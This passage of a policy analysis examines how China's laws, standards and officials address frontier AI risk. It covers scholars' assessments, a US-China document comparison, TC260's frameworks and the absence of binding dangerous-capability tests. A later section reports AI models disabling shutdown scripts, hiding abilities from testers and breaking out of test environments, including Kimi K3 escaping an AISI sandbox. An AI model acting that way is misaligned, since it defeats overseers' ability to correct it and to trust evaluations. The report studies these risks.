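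Loke attributed the delay to rivalry with the United States. As long as governments see AI as a technological competition, Loke said, they will hesitate to regulate harshly and will sometimes put competition ahead of safety. This explanation is plausible and fits the softening of the Interim Measures, but it is not the only one. In *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"; Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a symposium with authors from both camps, the editors write that most scholars now wanted to speed up a law but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. A National AI Office would also have to take powers from ministries that already regulate parts of the field, and Mingli Shi points out that an earlier attempt to put one body in charge of privacy left the work scattered among several.

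Loke passed on a forecast from Chinese legal advisers that China might prefer smaller pieces of legislation while it worked out what to do about a basic law. Wang and colleagues recommended much the same course, with narrow measures for urgent problems and local trials before a comprehensive law. The advisers' forecast has proved the most accurate, as China has largely taken this approach since. The labelling rules of 2025 and the rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne dates to 10 April 2026, each deal with a single problem.

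However, government departments issued most of these pieces, and the legislature contributed one general article in the Cybersecurity Law. Narrow rules also tend to respond to harms that officials can already see, such as faked videos or users who grow dependent on a chatbot. None of the new measures includes the critical AI category or the negative list, so the parts of the drafts most directly relevant to frontier models remain proposals.

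## Whether the Chinese system addresses frontier and catastrophic risks

Loke gave fairly favourable assessments of how the Chinese system addresses these risks in late 2024, in 2025 and in summer 2026. Loke thinks the Chinese government and leading Chinese developers know about the dangers of advanced AI and have begun to act on them. Most of Loke's evidence comes from speeches, research, voluntary pledges and draft laws. Loke says much less about what companies are required to do, which is where the Chinese system is weakest on these risks.

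### Chinese developers in late 2024

In the second part of the Preparing for AI interview, Cartwright asked whether Chinese companies shared the safety concerns of the American developer Anthropic or just wanted to catch up. Loke, who had followed the subject since 2021, said Chinese companies had long worked on robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or designed to make it fail. Interest in alignment grew sharply only after ChatGPT, and more among academics than in industry. It grew further with the international debate about extreme risks that led to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Loke thought a considerable gap in awareness between China and the West was closing, and cited Concordia AI's tracking of Chinese alignment papers.

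Loke wanted to know whether frontier companies monitor their models for risk, follow best practice and take part in international governance. Loke's main example was Zhipu, a leading model developer whose name the transcript renders as "Drupal". Zhipu had signed the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, although China's government did not join the statement that other governments issued there. Zhipu's chief executive had also shown interest in matching OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to align AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had already disbanded that team. Loke worried that Chinese companies, which follow American ones closely, might also copy a decision to postpone safety work.

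Loke also cited at least two panels of Chinese AI company heads, one including the then head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation. The speakers debated whether to speed AI up or worry about catastrophe. The academy's head described the Chinese position as centrist but was also concerned about the more extreme risks. According to Loke, the only speaker who wasn't especially worried was the head of 360, an internet security company, who argued that China must not be left behind.

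Loke concluded that the companies were "very risk aware", but wanted them to say more in public. Loke based this conclusion partly on the companies' close attention to Western debates and on the government's concern with keeping AI controllable. Those are good reasons to think that company heads have heard of the risks, but they don't show that any company tests its models for them. Of Loke's examples, only the Seoul commitments come close to showing that.

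Companies have become somewhat more open since then. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses a safety warning by DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng. Recent issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, cover a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. But a contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* rates every Chinese frontier company below Elon Musk's xAI on safety and transparency. The contributor also sees less than a one-in-five chance that DeepSeek secretly runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities.

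### The "global standard" remark

Loke's most favourable comment in the interview was that, compared with the global standard, "I think China's definitely meeting it". In context, this seems to refer to draft laws rather than the rules Chinese companies have to follow. Loke had just described the Scholars' Draft, with its safety tests and emergency drills, as an attempt to bring China closer to the best international practice, and the interview then turned directly to the Model Law. When Cartwright asked soon afterwards whether China's approach was the most sensible of any large country, Loke's first caveat was that neither draft was final.

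The remark is therefore about what Chinese legal scholars had proposed. It is fair as a comment on a proposal, but the European Union had already passed its AI Act, so Loke was comparing a proposal with a standard that included law. Loke also partly accepted the complaint that the world as a whole was doing too little.

Loke cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, as the government's own position. They valued its commitment to controllable AI and its call to share the technology with developing countries. The initiative is a diplomatic statement, but TC260 wrote its yearly safety frameworks from 2024 onwards to carry it out, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

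### Comparing Chinese and American documents

The 2025 paper that Loke co-wrote tested the claim of shared concern more systematically. In April 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones. The government texts came from a database of digital policy and a Concordia AI report. The team added white papers and technical reports by companies, 13 of them Chinese and three American. They left out local policies, think-tank reports and international declarations to see what each country tells its domestic audience, but they included the two expert drafts of an AI law.

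Researchers who read Chinese and English went through each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. This produced 241 Chinese quotations and 189 American ones. The researchers adapted their categories from AGORA, a classification from Georgetown University, and added one for "dangerous capabilities". This category covers abilities that could let an AI system cause very large-scale harm, such as helping to build weapons, attacking computer networks, persuading large numbers of people, or acting and copying itself without human control. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject.

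The countries agreed strongly on the need for reliable systems and for openness towards users. They agreed moderately on robustness, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and only weakly on privacy. The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities conceals large differences:

| Capability | Chinese documents | American documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Some mentions, usually as a kind of dangerous content | Frequent mentions, as practical help to people building weapons |
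| Cyber attacks | TC260's 2024 standard notes that AI could write malware | Biden's executive order covers autonomous cyber capabilities |
| Mass persuasion | Little recognition as a dangerous capability | Developers' documents flag it, though Biden's order does not |
| Autonomy, self-replication and escaping oversight | Some evidence of concern | Much wider discussion |

In one example from the paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark as illegal content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. That approach tests whether a model gives a forbidden answer, whereas Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find online. A chatbot can pass the content test by refusing to answer, even though the underlying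 model has the knowledge and would provide it once someone removed the refusals. The test is therefore an especially poor guide to open-weight models, which users can alter.

TC260's 2024 generative AI standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues give no reason for the change. They conclude that Chinese evaluations focus less on capabilities relevant to national security and more, though not exclusively, on politically sensitive content. This assessment is less favourable than Loke's solo comments, but Loke wrote the paper with others, so it doesn't show that Loke changed their mind.

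The authors acknowledge several limits. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they labelled the passages. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and policy has changed quickly since. Much of the American side rests on Biden's order, which President Trump later rescinded. Reading the documents also reveals little about how anyone applies them.

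The ratings measure how similarly the two countries talk about a danger, and company white papers and unadopted draft laws can count as evidence alongside binding rules. The two countries could therefore be rated as in "moderate" agreement on dangerous capabilities even if neither requires anyone to test for them.

### Xi's "internal" and "external" risks

Later in 2025, Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in an op-ed for The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI and was "taking meaningful steps on governance and safety", though they said its approach was not perfect. They cited a 2024 Communist Party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They also cited the government's work on an AI law, which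 has since made little visible progress.

Loke's 2026 commentary, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, cites stronger evidence about the leadership. Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, for the first time in the event's nine years, and distinguished risks "internal" and "external" to AI systems. Loke argues that these terms overlap with Western concerns about misalignment, misuse and the control of frontier AI, "even if the language differs". Loke writes that the United States and China face a similar and growing set of dangers and should coordinate on them selectively.

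The terms overlap, but less neatly than Loke's summary suggests. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, translates the pair as "intrinsic and derivative". Those are close to two of the three groups of risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). If Xi was using the words as TC260 does, the internal group includes a model that deceives its testers, as Loke's reading would suggest, but also made-up answers, careless data labelling and foreign governments cutting off China's supply of chips. TC260 puts most misuse in a third group, the risks of application. It lists escape from human control among the derivative risks, along with AI's effects on society and the environment.

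The two terms could thus cover almost anything that might go wrong with AI. Xi's statement in the same speech that AI should "always remain under human control" is better evidence for Loke's argument, though it too has more than one possible meaning. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets Beijing's emphasis on human control as resistance to AI that trains itself into a superintelligence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which suggests they are less alarmed than many Western safety researchers.

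### What regulators and their advisers prioritise

Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and was more sceptical. Graylin found that regulators were preoccupied with information control and paid comparatively little attention to misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Graylin therefore expects American proposals about loss of control to make no progress in Beijing, and thinks talks about stopping criminals and terrorists are more likely to succeed.

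Paul Triolo, who was also there, thinks this is starting to change. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and reports a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". The main evidence Triolo gives is a growing network of institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and now also tests what models and AI agents can do and how they fail. In Beijing, a group under the scientist Zeng Yi has developed a benchmark that extends to catastrophic and existential risks.

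The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin is describing regulators and commercial laboratories, while Triolo is mainly describing safety institutions, some of which Graylin says are paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings influence whether regulators approve the model. China may therefore be getting much better at finding dangerous capabilities while its regulators continue to check chatbots for political content.

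A November 2025 CAICT report gives a clearer picture of official priorities. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it called for long-term monitoring. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium. This method makes sense for routine inspections but works badly for irreversible disasters, which require preparation before they look likely.

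CAICT took cyber attacks more seriously. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts. This exercise is much closer to a test of dangerous capabilities than anything in the content rules, and it shows that a state-linked body can run one. CAICT has since widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, as AI Safety in China reported in 2026.

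### Official moves on loss of control

Official texts have become more specific each year. In its first framework, in 2024, TC260 said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents that told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The day before TC260 published its third framework, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wants a comprehensive system of risk prevention set up quickly.

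Framework 3.0, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026, goes furthest. TC260 now treats some of these dangers as having already occurred, citing reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also says that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for research into common norms on catastrophic risk. CAICT's judgement, made less than a year earlier, that loss of control was unlikely in the near term now looks dated. In a similar incident in August 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

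These developments support Loke's claim that the two countries' concerns overlap, and Triolo's claim that Chinese thinking is changing. Loke's commentary came out before Framework 3.0 and does not mention CAICT's ranking or the agent guidelines.

### Does any binding rule require tests for dangerous capabilities?

As of late 2026, none appears to. A test of this kind would find out whether a model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into a secured network or evade attempts to shut it down. These are the texts that come closest:

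| Text | Status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | An assessment before launch, with pass marks that concern the chatbot's answers |
| Machine-learning standard GB/T 42888-2023 | Recommended | Tests of whether a system withstands attack |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding | A general commitment by the state to prevent risks |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidelines | Developers should be able to detect and stop misbehaving agents |
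| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Not binding | A description of the dangers and advice on managing them |
| Scholars' Draft, Article 77 | Proposal | Regular safety tests and monitoring of capabilities |

AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that China's first national AI security standards, finalised that year, continued to focus on current harms instead of frontier risks. Officials reviewing a chatbot may well ask it how to make explosives, so the existing assessment could catch some crude misuse. But it would not measure what the underlying model can do, and it doesn't apply to models that companies use only internally.

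Loke does not claim that such a duty exists. In the 2026 commentary they expect Beijing to ban clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" in open-weight models, and to continue exploring testing before release and monitoring afterwards. "Exploring" accurately describes where China stands, so Loke's favourable view of Chinese governance is partly a forecast.

Officials could close much of this gap without a new law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed Framework 3.0 in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). He said the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it to judge companies. TC260's content tests became in this way a practical condition for launching a chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment expected the previous framework to foreshadow technical standards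 and possibly regulation. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group in 2026. If it added tests for dangerous capabilities to the standard officials already use to approve chatbots, developers of public services would effectively have to run them.

A standard could not easily give the state the power to stop a dangerous project, though. Zhou Hui, who leads the Model Law team, has argued that the State Council needs explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou sees this as a step to take after a comprehensive AI law, and concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether China needs such a law now. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.
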